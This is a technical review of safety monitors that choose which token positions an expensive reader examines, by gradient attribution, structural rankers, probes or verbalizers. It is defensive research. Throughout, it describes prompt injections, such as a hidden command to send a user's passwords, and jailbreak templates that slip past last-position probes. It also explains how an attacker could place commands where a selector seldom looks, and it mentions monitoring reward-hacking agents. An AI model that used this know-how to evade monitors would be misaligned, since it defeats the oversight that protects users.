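# Reliability of gradient attribution for choosing what a safety monitor reads

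## How a monitor that reads selected positions works

A safety monitor for a language model is a program that examines the text the model receives or produces, and sometimes the model's internal computations, and flags signs of harm. Examining everything can take too much computation, especially when the examining tool is itself a language model that writes a paragraph about each word. Some monitors therefore work in two stages. First, a selector that uses little computation scores every position in the text. Then a reader that uses more computation examines only the highest-scoring positions.

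Gradient attribution is one way to produce the scores. It is a family of methods that use the slopes of a neural network's output to estimate how much each part of an input influences that output. Researchers built these methods mainly to explain predictions to people, who can be misled when an explanation is wrong. In a monitor, a wrong score can instead cause the harmful passage to be dropped before it is examined.

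### From text to hidden states

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The transcript, including the system message and the markers that separate the speakers, is 400 tokens long, where each token is a word or part of a word. An attacker has hidden a sentence in the page, at tokens 211 to 226 of the transcript, that tells the assistant to send the user's saved passwords to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, and the monitor should flag it.

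The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly by a calculation on that list alone and partly through attention, which brings in information from other positions (in most chat models, only earlier ones). The list at one position after one layer is a hidden state, often called an activation. A position is a token's place in the text together with the hidden states the model computes there. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and rescales these into probabilities for the next token.

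Attention complicates the choice of positions because a position can hold information about other tokens as well as its own. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, warn that the representation of one word may encode information from any of the words around it. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, cite earlier work in which models gathered the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and certain nouns. So the full stop after the planted sentence may reveal the attack better than the word "send" does. An evidence position is any position from which the reader could recognise the threat. It may lie outside the harmful words, and some harmful words may not be evidence positions.

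### Scoring the positions

Ranking the 400 positions by gradients requires a target output, a single number computed by the model whose dependence on each position the selector can measure. For example, Token Highlighter, a defence by Hu and colleagues against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), uses the log-probability that the reply opens with an agreeing phrase such as "Sure, here's". *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes the reasoning: a successful jailbreak tricks the model into starting with an affirmative answer, so the tokens that most affect that start are suspicious.

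The gradient of the target output with respect to an embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope measures how fast the target output would change if that number changed by a tiny amount. A forward pass through the model computes the output, and one backward pass then computes the gradients at all 400 positions.

A list of slopes is not yet a score. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, set out three common ways of reducing it to one number per position. Write $x_i$ for the embedding at position $i$, $x$ for all the embeddings together and $F(x)$ for the target output. The gradient norm is the length of the list of slopes:

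$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \rVert_2$$

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i$$

Integrated gradients averages the slopes over $m$ steps between a baseline input $b$, which stands for the absence of information, and the real input:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} F\!\left(b + \tfrac{j}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

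The extra steps deal with saturation, where an input matters but small changes to it don't affect the output. They also multiply the compute needed. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, gives a figure of roughly 50 to 300 passes through the model.

Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. Gradient times input and integrated gradients aim to measure saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed to the output. A model can be very sensitive at a position whose current token contributed little. The norm also has no sign, so it cannot separate a token that pushes towards compliance from one that pushes towards refusal. The other two scores can be negative, so the selector's designer has to decide how to handle large negative values.

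The selector sorts the positions by score and passes the top $k$ to the reader, where $k$ is the budget. At $k = 20$, it keeps 5% of the 400 positions in the example transcript and discards the other 380. Selector recall is the share of harmful inputs for which the reader receives at least one evidence position.

Versions of this design already exist. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses Token Highlighter's gradient norm to score tokens in the documents a model retrieves before answering, and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens to find the answer an attacker has planted there. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for the reading step. It studies which positions an auditor should choose when a model that describes hidden states in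 words can be run on only $k$ of them. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues tested thirteen signals from inside the model, none of them a gradient. They generated a description at every position, then calculated how many of the descriptions about the threat each signal's ranking would have kept within a given budget. Much of the evidence on gradient selectors for safety monitoring therefore has to come from related work, such as text classification.

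### From selected positions to a verdict

Several different tools can read the selected positions. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. In the standard form that Tillman and Mossing describe, it is a logistic regression on one layer: it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Probing can add almost no computation, since the model has already computed the hidden states while producing its answer. That weakens the case for using a selector to save computation with a linear probe. Many probes also work with a fixed position. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, takes the hidden states at the final input position from several layers and combines the layer scores into one decision.

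A guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, is a separate language model that sorts prompts or responses into safety categories. Behind a selector, it would receive only fragments of the text. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, show how much a guard model's verdict can depend on a few fragments. They trained a model to locate the evidence in conversations that become unsafe over several turns, then deleted the words it ranked highest, up to 15% of what the user had written. On 926 conversations from a dataset called Geometry, this changed 50.6% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" decisions to "safe", compared with 17.7% for random deletion. A small, well-chosen part of a conversation can evidently determine the verdict, which is encouraging for selection, but a selector that discards that part can reverse the verdict.

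The reader that needs the most compute is an activation verbalizer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in English and a second model to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. They rewarded descriptions that allowed a close reconstruction. The verbalizer writes a short passage about the hidden state at one layer and one position, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical to do this for every token of a long transcript. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since extended the method to use several layers and positions at once.

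A verbalizer produces text, so something else has to turn the text into a verdict. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) built a complete monitor to detect coding agents cheating on their tasks. They verbalized hidden states at eight evenly spaced positions in each transcript and gave the descriptions either to a small language model or to a word-counting classifier trained on labelled examples. The small language model performed at or barely above chance. Descriptions from arbitrary positions mostly concerned the local format, such as command-line output, and on one task they were almost the same for cheating and honest runs. Larger language models recovered more from the same descriptions, so position was not the only problem. Bowkis and Africa still include better position selection among the next experiments they propose, and suggest attribution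 as one way to do it.

The monitor has to reduce the reader's outputs at the $k$ positions to one score for the transcript, whatever kind of reader it uses. Taking the highest output is a natural rule when a single clear sign of an attack should be enough. The monitor then flags the transcript if the score is above a threshold.

A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A common way to set the threshold is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate first. *Gradient Cuff* (2024), a jailbreak detector, uses a set of benign queries before deployment to find a threshold that keeps refusals of those queries within a limit the operator chooses, such as 5%. In a two-stage monitor, the benign queries must also go through the selector. The highest of 20 reader scores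 will tend to be lower than the highest of 400, so a threshold fitted to full transcripts would be too high.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. Tillman and Mossing compute it for whole passages. Torrielli and colleagues compute it for positions, to measure how well the ranking places positions whose descriptions concern the threat above the rest. A high AUROC for positions does not guarantee a good selector, because only the top of the ranking reaches the reader.

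### Selection is not explanation

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretation as extracting knowledge from a model to explain its behaviour in terms that people can understand. Attribution scores usually serve that purpose. Bastings and Filippova observe that papers often don't state who the intended user is, and that the user is typically a developer who wants to understand a model and perhaps improve it. A recent medical example is *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), which multiplies gradients by hidden states to estimate how each token of a prompt pushes a model towards answering HIGH or LOW risk. It displays the scores on a colour scale and presents the comparison as an illustration, not a statistical test.

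A person who looks at such a colour map has the whole prompt in front of them. If the strongest colour falls on a comma, they can still read the sentence and trust the method a little less. Nobody looks at a selector's scores, so if it passes the comma to the reader instead of the planted command, the monitor reports a clean transcript. Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that selective inspection could miss threats.

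Selection can tolerate more error in the scores than explanation can, because it uses only whether each position is in the top $k$. The scores can be badly wrong in size, and even in order, without doing harm as long as one evidence position stays in the top $k$. They also don't have to be faithful, meaning that they don't have to reflect what the model really relied on. Jain and colleagues make this point about FRESH, their early version of the two-stage design for ordinary text classification. One model supplies importance scores, from gradients or from attention, and a second model learns to classify each document from the top-scoring words alone. However poor the scores, the selected words are a faithful explanation of the second model's decision, because that model had no other input. This guarantee is of little use for a monitor, because the text the selector discarded may have contained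 evidence too.

Their results also show that how much selection hurts classification depends on the material. On full-length film reviews, F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.95 with the full text to 0.93 with only the 30% of words that had the highest gradient scores. On single sentences averaging 17 words, it fell from 0.90 to 0.68 when 20% of the words were kept. A long review repeats its opinion, so a generous selection will probably include it at least once. The film-review result is therefore weak evidence about planted commands, which may occur only once in a long transcript.

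### A toy model with three inputs

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate a weakness of gradients with a tiny network of two inputs, whose output stops responding once their sum exceeds 1. Adding a harmless third input turns it into a selection problem small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(a, b, c) = \min(1,\, a + b) + 0.1c$$

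Here $f$ is the target output. Each variable is 1 when its piece of text is present and 0 when it is absent. Values in between are allowed so that slopes can be defined. The variables $a$ and $b$ stand for two harmful phrases, such as two wordings of the same planted command. Either one alone brings the first term to its maximum of 1. The variable $c$ stands for a harmless word that changes the output slightly. All three are present, so $a = b = c = 1$.

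If each piece of text counts as one position, $a$ and $b$ are evidence positions and $c$ is not. With a budget of one position, the selector succeeds if it passes $a$ or $b$ to the monitor and fails if it passes $c$. In real transcripts, a phrase covers several positions, each embedding is a long list of numbers, and attention spreads evidence across positions. The toy model is enough to prove that a scoring rule can fail in a certain way, but not to estimate how often it fails in practice.

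### What the builder has to decide

A builder must first decide whether the monitor should select positions at all. The reader could instead examine every position or a fixed few. A structural ranker, which orders positions by chat role, segment and index without using the model's internals, might also work with less computation. If the builder uses gradients to select positions, they must choose the target output and the formula that turns its gradient into a score. Both choices affect how much saturation can hide a position that contains evidence, so the builder also needs a way to detect saturation and correct for it. If the correction is integrated gradients, the builder must also choose a baseline.

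Plausible scores may still depend more on the text and the network's architecture than on anything the model learned. A randomisation test checks for this by scrambling the learned weights or the training labels and seeing whether the scores change. Attention weights provide another ranking with little computation, but the builder needs a policy for transcripts on which attention and gradients disagree. The builder then has to set the budget and the threshold, and doing this well requires working out how many missed detections a given rate of missed positions will cause. Finally, the builder must decide which tests the selector has to pass, and on which harmful inputs, before anyone relies on the absence of an alert.

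## Whether to read all positions, fixed positions or selected ones

A monitor that reads only selected positions can miss an attack because the selector discarded the evidence, a failure that reading every position avoids. The main reason to accept this risk is to save compute, and how much selection saves depends mostly on which reader the monitor uses.

### What selection saves

In a model with 8 billion parameters, a hidden state is a list of about 4,000 numbers, so a linear probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per position. The model needs about 16 billion operations to compute the hidden states at that position. Probing every position therefore increases the total computation by about one part in two million, and any gradient selector would use more computation than it saved. Larger probes also cost very little to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready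 Probes For Gemini*, estimate that their probes, which use every position of a prompt, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

A verbalizer takes far more compute because it writes a new passage for each position. Torrielli and colleagues report that the publicly released verbalizers average 130 tokens per passage, so a verbalizer would write about 130,000 tokens for a transcript of 1,000 positions. A 5% budget would reduce that to 6,500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about 500 tokens per position and consider it impractical to verbalize every position once a transcript exceeds roughly ten thousand tokens.

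Selecting positions takes compute, which reduces the compute saved by reading fewer of them. A token-pass is the compute needed to run one token through the model once. A verbalizer is a retrained copy of the model it describes, so each token it writes takes about one token-pass. A backward pass down to the embeddings takes about as much compute as a forward pass, because it skips the weight gradients that training requires. Integrated gradients with 32 steps needs 32 forward and 32 backward passes over all 1,000 positions, or 64,000 token-passes.

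| Method for a 1,000-position transcript | Selector | Verbalizer | Total token-passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalize every position | 0 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Verbalize 50, chosen by integrated gradients (32 steps) | 64,000 | 6,500 | 70,500 |
| Verbalize 50, chosen by a single gradient | 2,000 | 6,500 | 8,500 |
| Verbalize 50, chosen by a structural ranker | almost 0 | 6,500 | 6,500 |

So integrated gradients uses up about half of what selection was supposed to save. For $n$ positions, a budget of $k$, $g$ tokens per passage and $m$ steps, selecting takes less arithmetic than reading everything only if

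$$2mn + gk < gn, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m < \frac{g}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

For 130-token passages and a 5% budget, the limit is 61 steps. Attribution usually takes 50 to 300 steps, so a thorough one would take more arithmetic than verbalizing the whole transcript. For 500-token passages, the limit rises to 237 steps. Even when the selector takes more arithmetic, it may still shorten the delay before a verdict, because a forward or backward pass handles all positions in parallel, while a verbalizer writes each passage one token at a time.

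A guard model reads the transcript in a single forward pass and gives a short answer, so it needs only about one token-pass per position. Computing even one gradient takes more compute than that if the model that supplies the gradients is the same size as the guard model. Selecting positions by gradient can therefore save compute only if the guard model is much larger.

### Reading only the last position

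The simplest fixed rule is to read the last position of the prompt, because attention can carry information there from all earlier positions. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested this rule on jailbreaks with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, a monitor that examines the final hidden state before the model replies and activates a separate refusal component only if the probe fires. The training prompts were plain harmful and benign requests, with no jailbreaks. Doda then tested the probes on new harmful requests, each in plain form and inside jailbreak templates, which disguise a request with role play or other framing.

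The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests on every model. Inside the templates, detection fell to 72.2% on Llama, 86.9% on Mistral and 63.6% on OLMo3. Lowering the threshold would add false alarms, and the probes already flagged between 23% and 36% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Widening the probe sixteenfold didn't reliably help either. It raised detection by about six points on Llama and less than one on Mistral, but lowered it by eight on OLMo3.

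Doda then ran the same probes at earlier positions. Token matching could locate the original request in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe fired on the request but not at the last position. However, using the highest score over all positions flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. On Llama, the highest score in a harmless prompt averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the last position. A high score somewhere in the harmful request is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected the harm, which weakens the case for choosing positions more carefully based on these 279 jailbreaks.

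Part of the trouble is probably that Doda's probes were trained only on last positions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that hidden states at intermediate positions have a different average and spread from those at the last position. In its experiments, a direction fitted at the last position always did worse when it was used to score every position and the highest score was taken. The paper attributes this to applying the direction at positions it wasn't fitted on, and leaves open whether a direction fitted on all positions would do better.

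Doda also tried a detector that uses the whole sequence. It compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one on harmful prompts and one on benign prompts. A hidden Markov model assigns a probability to a sequence by treating it as movement between a few unobserved states, here two. If the harmful and benign models assign probabilities $P_H$ and $P_B$ to the compressed hidden states at the $n$ positions of the user's text, the score is

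$$s = \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{P_H}{P_B}.$$

This detector uses all the positions, with no selector. With the same plain training prompts and no tuning on jailbreaks, it caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-position probes had missed. Its false-positive rate on XSTest was 6% to 15%, lower than the probes' on every model. Doda presents it as a diagnostic, not a finished monitor, and hasn't tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

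Reading only the last position can be the right choice for short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared ways of reading a simple probe across 20 domains, on texts of at most 512 tokens. The last position gave a mean AUROC of 0.952, against 0.885 for the highest score over all positions and 0.853 for the mean score. In a jailbreak, however, the attacker decides what text comes between the harmful request and the last position, so a monitor that reads only that position gives the attacker some control over its only evidence.

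### Reading every position with a probe

A probe that scores every position still needs a rule for combining the scores. As the text gets longer, the mean becomes more likely to miss an attack, and the maximum becomes more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose a probe gives a score of 10 to each of the 16 tokens of a planted command and −0.1 to every other token. The mean is about 0.30 in a 400-token transcript and −0.10 in one of 100,000 tokens, so a threshold of 0 catches the first attack and misses the second. The maximum avoids this dilution, but every extra position is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless position independently crossed the threshold once in 10,000 times, a harmless transcript of 400 positions would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time, and one of 100,000 positions almost always would. Neighbouring scores are not independent, so the second figure is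 too high, but the false alarm rate still rises with length.

Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, some close to a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of code.

| Rule for combining positions | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
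|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe's scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Mean with learned attention weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest score per attention head | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest weighted mean over 10 neighbouring positions | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The last rule works because ten neighbouring positions are enough to smooth out a single stray score but too few to dilute a short request. Training the second probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A better rule for combining scores reduced misses nearly as much without that expense.

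Domain vocabulary is another source of false alarms. A biologist's harmless question may contain the same terms as a request for help with a weapon. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make a probe depend less on single words. They average the scores over a sliding window of 16 positions and then average the eight highest windows:

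$$S = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_8}{8}.$$

Here $w_1$ is the highest window mean in the text, $w_2$ the second highest, and so on. A training penalty also discourages uneven scores within harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate rose by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes, with negligible extra compute at run time. However, successive windows overlap in 15 of their 16 positions, so one very high score raises 16 windows at once and could supply all eight windows. The rule therefore dilutes an isolated spike but doesn't guarantee that separate passages support the verdict. The gains were smaller on general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, where the method trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points.

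Learned weights over positions are a soft form of selection, and they require enough harmful examples to learn from. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with learned attention weights to a plain mean, using training data in which violations were rare. Without rebalancing the data, the learned weights did consistently worse. According to the paper, this is because a model can fit such data well by getting the harmless majority right, so training does little to shift weight onto the harmful positions.

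Probes that read all positions still miss attacks that a more expensive monitor can catch. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attacks as innocent-looking stories, their chosen probe missed 42.46% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor, missed 20.65%. They combined the two monitors by selecting whole prompts for the language model. The probe examines every prompt and decides the cases where its score is very high or very low, and the language model reads the rest in full. Passing about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower measured error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The combination can still miss an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because the language model never reads that prompt.

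### Giving the reader several positions at once

Some compute-heavy readers can read many positions in a single run. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in hidden states from another model and answer questions about them. The hidden states go into placeholder tokens in one prompt, followed by a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?". Reading 1,000 positions would therefore add about 1,000 placeholders and one short answer, instead of 1,000 separate passages.

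Karvonen and colleagues compared reading the full sequence with reading a single position, which they chose by hand where they expected the information to be concentrated. For two tasks this was the token that opens the assistant's turn, and for another it was the last token of a person's name. Reading the full sequence did better on every task except Taboo, in which a model hints at a secret word that it has learned not to say. Reading a short stretch could do better than either, as on a task about the user's gender, where reading the last ten positions raised accuracy from 0.970 to 0.995. They recommend the full sequence as a default, because someone auditing a real model usually has no correct answers for testing which positions work best.

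The target prompts in these tests were short, often a single sentence, and much of the training used at most 50 neighbouring positions, so the results don't show that an oracle can find one planted command among thousands of positions. A reader with many neighbouring hidden states can also reconstruct the original words and answer from those. Bazzani and Mossing saw signs of this when they gave a verbalizer 12 consecutive positions. Its longest verbatim quotations from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for a verbalizer with one position, and it improved clearly on only one of their evaluations. Quoting the text isn't harmful in a monitor, but a guard model could read the same text directly with much less compute.

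### Spreading a few readings across the transcript

If a verbalizer can read only a few positions, an even grid is the most neutral choice, but it is a poor way to find short passages. Eight evenly spaced positions in a 4,000-token transcript are 500 tokens apart, so the chance that one lands inside a 16-token command is about 3%. Attention may carry evidence to other positions, but the monitor for cheating coding agents that used such a grid mostly obtained descriptions of the local text format. Torrielli and colleagues note that choosing positions by attention weight did no better than the grid for that monitor.

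That project had more success when it created a new position to read, by adding a question such as "Did the agent reward-hack?" to the end of the transcript and verbalizing the hidden state at the yes-or-no answer. A trained classifier did better with this one description than with the eight from the grid on two groups of transcripts, and about equally well on another. A probe at the answer did better still overall. Adding a question takes only a few tokens and makes the model gather information relevant to that question at a position the builder has chosen. Any method for selecting which positions to verbalize should have to outperform this approach.

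Random positions have the same weakness as a grid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues verbalized 50 random positions in each response to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, this suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's written reasoning. The remark expressing the suspicion took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If it covered 20 tokens out of 3,000, 50 random positions would include at least one of them only 28% of the time. But the descriptions at positions right next to the remark didn't mention the suspicion, so even a perfect text search for the remark might not have led to an evidence position.

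### Ranking positions for a verbalizer

Torrielli and colleagues measured directly which positions yield descriptions of a threat. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the four open models for which trained verbalizers were available. Two of their four datasets contain prompt injections. OpenPromptInjection has instructions planted in data that the model should process, and Tensor Trust has attacks that people wrote against a model guarding an access code. Liars' Bench contains honest and lying replies, and the last dataset comes from models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Liars' Bench covers two of the models and the other datasets cover all four, for a total of 14 combinations of dataset and model.

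Verbalizing every position in every transcript produced 4,705,657 descriptions. Another language model then read each description separately and answered yes or no to whether it concerned the threat.

Torrielli and colleagues tested thirteen signals that come from a single forward pass. Four use the model's next-token probabilities, such as how uncertain the model is about the next token. Four use attention, and five use the size or change of the hidden states. None of the thirteen is a gradient, so the study does not estimate how well gradient selection would work. However, the structural ranker they compared the signals against could also serve as a baseline for gradient selection. This ranker is a logistic regression that uses a position's chat role, segment (input, template tokens before the reply, or reply) and index. They trained it on the relevance labels of four-fifths of the transcripts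 and tested it on the rest.

The structural ranker had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. Its AUROC ranged from 0.649 to 0.943, while the median signal reached 0.584, even after choosing the better direction for each signal. Combining two signals helped, but usually not enough to match the structural ranker. In the ten combinations where relevant positions were scarce, with eight positions chosen per transcript, 49% of the structural ranker's choices were relevant, compared with 39% for the best pairs of signals and 19% for random choice.

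Reading only the 5% of positions that the structural ranker chose produced at least one relevant description in nearly as many transcripts as reading every position did. The ratio was 0.995 on OpenPromptInjection, 0.958 on the secret-word models and 1.000 on Tensor Trust, but 0.813 on Liars' Bench, where the signs of a lie are spread over the conversation. Requiring three relevant descriptions is a sensible precaution because verbalizers sometimes invent details, but it reduced the ratio to 0.785 on OpenPromptInjection and 0.568 on the secret-word models.

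Random choice also did well, with 0.761 on OpenPromptInjection and 1.000 on Tensor Trust, because relevant positions were common. About 18% of positions in OpenPromptInjection were relevant, and 5% of a typical transcript there is seven positions, so seven random picks include a relevant one with probability $1 - 0.82^7 \approx 0.75$. On Tensor Trust, between 68% and 86% of all positions were relevant, so a selector could add almost nothing. Estimating the share of relevant positions from a small sample of descriptions is a quick way to find out whether selection can help at all.

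### Signals that reverse or pick useless positions

One problem with using the thirteen signals to select positions is that high values of a signal can mark the relevant positions for one threat, while low values mark them for another. A planted instruction is ordinary fluent text, so the relevant positions in OpenPromptInjection tended to be ones where the model was fairly certain about the next token. But a model that is withholding a word tends to be uncertain where the word would go.

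One signal measures how much of a hidden state's total size comes from a few channels that are almost always large. On Qwen, high values of this signal marked relevant positions in the secret-word transcripts with an AUROC of 0.796, the best result of any signal in the study. The same rule on the same model had an AUROC of 0.261 for prompt injections, much worse than choosing at random. Tuning such a selector on one threat could therefore steer the reader away from relevant positions for another.

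The second failure occurs at the top of the ranking. In seven of the ten combinations with scarce relevant positions, the position that the best signal ranked first was irrelevant in every transcript. This was true even of the signal with the AUROC of 0.796, although 54% of its top eight positions were relevant. In most of these cases, the top-ranked position had abnormally large hidden-state values and was typically the first token of the text, regardless of the text's content. One irrelevant position among hundreds barely lowers AUROC, but a monitor that can read only one position would read an irrelevant one.

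Some gradient scores may have the same problem. If a selector multiplies the gradient by a hidden state from the middle of the model, those abnormally large values enter the score directly. An easy check is to print the top-ranked positions for a few dozen unrelated transcripts. If the same template or opening token keeps ranking first, the selector is wasting part of the budget.

### Relevance is not detection

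The labels in this study measure whether a description is relevant to a threat, which it can be without revealing an attack. On OpenPromptInjection, positions inside the planted instruction received relevant descriptions 13 to 66 times as often as other positions in the same user message. But the system message, which contains no attack, received them even more often, 28% to 47% of the time compared with 22% to 34% inside the planted text. The system message states the real task, and a description of a legitimate instruction can apparently count as relevant to a question about embedded instructions. Such descriptions are counted as successes in the ratio of 0.995. A ranker trained on these labels can therefore do well by choosing positions that would look the same without an attack.

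Tensor Trust has a similar defect. A model that follows its original instruction to protect the access code can produce "relevant" descriptions even when there is no attack. Relevant descriptions were less common in transcripts where the attack succeeded.

Descriptions that openly identified an injection were rare. Among roughly 110,000 positions from 800 transcripts per model, Torrielli and colleagues counted 45 on Qwen, 181 on Gemma-3-12B, 5 on Gemma-3-27B and 137 on Llama. Even if each came from a different transcript, a monitor with an unlimited budget that flagged only explicit statements would catch at most 23% of the attacks on Gemma-3-12B and fewer than 1% on Gemma-3-27B. A trained classifier might detect attacks from weaker hints, but the study doesn't include one or report a false-positive rate.

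The structural ranker's success also depends on the threat staying in roughly the same place. Each dataset puts it in a fixed part of the conversation, and the ranker learned from labelled examples of that arrangement. The median transcript lengths were between 74 and 264 positions, whereas an agent's transcript might include a retrieved page of 5,000 tokens. Chat role and index can identify that page but cannot show which sentence in it is malicious. An attacker who knew the ranking could also put the command where the ranker seldom looks. A score based on content could help most in this situation, and gradients are one candidate.

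Structure is still useful for choosing a few positions that the monitor always reads. In three of the four datasets, the best shared pair of signals generally ranked the template tokens between the user's message and the reply above the rest of the input. On Liars' Bench, where it ranked them lower, these tokens still produced relevant descriptions two to four times as often as the rest of the input. The model computes their hidden states before it starts to answer, so a monitor can read them in time to stop the reply. Reading only these positions is risky, because the text before them can hide a request from a probe at the end of the prompt, as in Doda's jailbreaks.

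### When selection is worth the risk

A probe over every position, with a combining rule that suits the length of the text, is a good starting point. Selecting positions becomes worth considering if that probe misses attacks that a more compute-intensive reader catches, and if that reader's compute grows steeply with the number of positions. At present, this mostly applies to verbalizers. With linear probes and guard models of ordinary size, a gradient selector adds compute and risk.

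Even with a verbalizer, the builder should compare selection with other uses of the same compute. For 1,000 transcripts of 1,000 positions each, a budget of 5% of positions allows 50,000 descriptions. The monitor could read 50 positions in every transcript, or every position in the 50 transcripts that the probe scores as most suspicious. Reading 50 full transcripts is better if the probe ranks transcripts well, since the monitor then covers all the evidence in each one. Selecting positions is better if the probe often scores harmful transcripts as harmless and the selector reliably finds an evidence position in them.

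The builder should test the gradient selector on harmful transcripts in which the threat's position varies. The selector should lead to more detections than random positions, a structural ranker and a question added at the end of the transcript, all at the same false-positive rate and total compute. If it can't beat all three, the builder should use whichever of them did best.

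## Choosing which output to differentiate and how to score each position

A gradient measures influence on one number, the target output. If that number has little to do with the threat, the selector ranks the wrong positions first even when it computes every gradient correctly.

The choice of target can change which tokens rank highest, even when the model, text and scoring formula stay the same. In the 400-token transcript, a web page hides a command to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the assistant's ordinary reply would begin "Here is a summary". If the target is the log-probability of that opening, the largest gradients will probably fall on the user's request for a summary, because the request makes the model open that way. If the target is the log-probability of a tool call that sends data to an outside address, the planted command is much more likely to rank high.

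Four kinds of target are available to a selector:

| Target output | What a high-scoring position influences | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of an agreeing reply | Whether the model agrees to the request | Models agree to harmless requests too |
| Probability of the first reply token | How the reply starts | Harmful and ordinary replies may start alike |
| Length of a hidden state | The overall size of an internal state | Size may have nothing to do with harm |
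| The reader's own score | Whether the reader would raise an alarm | Computing it may mean running the reader |

Differentiating a reply's probability $P$ gives the same ranking of positions as differentiating $\log P$, because the gradient of $P$ is $P$ times the gradient of $\log P$, and $P$ is the same for every position in a transcript.

### The agreeing reply

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, use one fixed sentence as the target, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The model doesn't have to generate this sentence, because the defence appends it to the user's prompt and computes its log-probability. The defence scores each prompt token by the norm of the log-probability's gradient at that token. It then multiplies the embeddings of the top-scoring quarter of tokens by a factor $\beta$, which is 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the model answers the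 altered prompt. Hu and colleagues shrink the tokens instead of deleting them because earlier work had found that deletion made answers to ordinary questions considerably worse.

Token Highlighter weakens the chosen tokens without passing them to a reader or classifying the prompt as harmful. It still depends on the ranking, as a monitor does, because the tokens that make a jailbreak work keep their full strength if they fall outside the top quarter. Wrongly ranking a harmless token in the top quarter makes the answer to an innocent question slightly worse, whereas in a monitor the same error uses up one place in the budget.

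A quarter is also a large share, equal to 100 positions in the example transcript, compared with 20 under a 5% budget. A ranking that is good enough for Token Highlighter could therefore be too poor for a monitor. Hu and colleagues' tests on six kinds of jailbreak included a version of the method that shrinks randomly chosen tokens. A builder should include the same control, because disturbing any quarter of a prompt might break a fragile attack.

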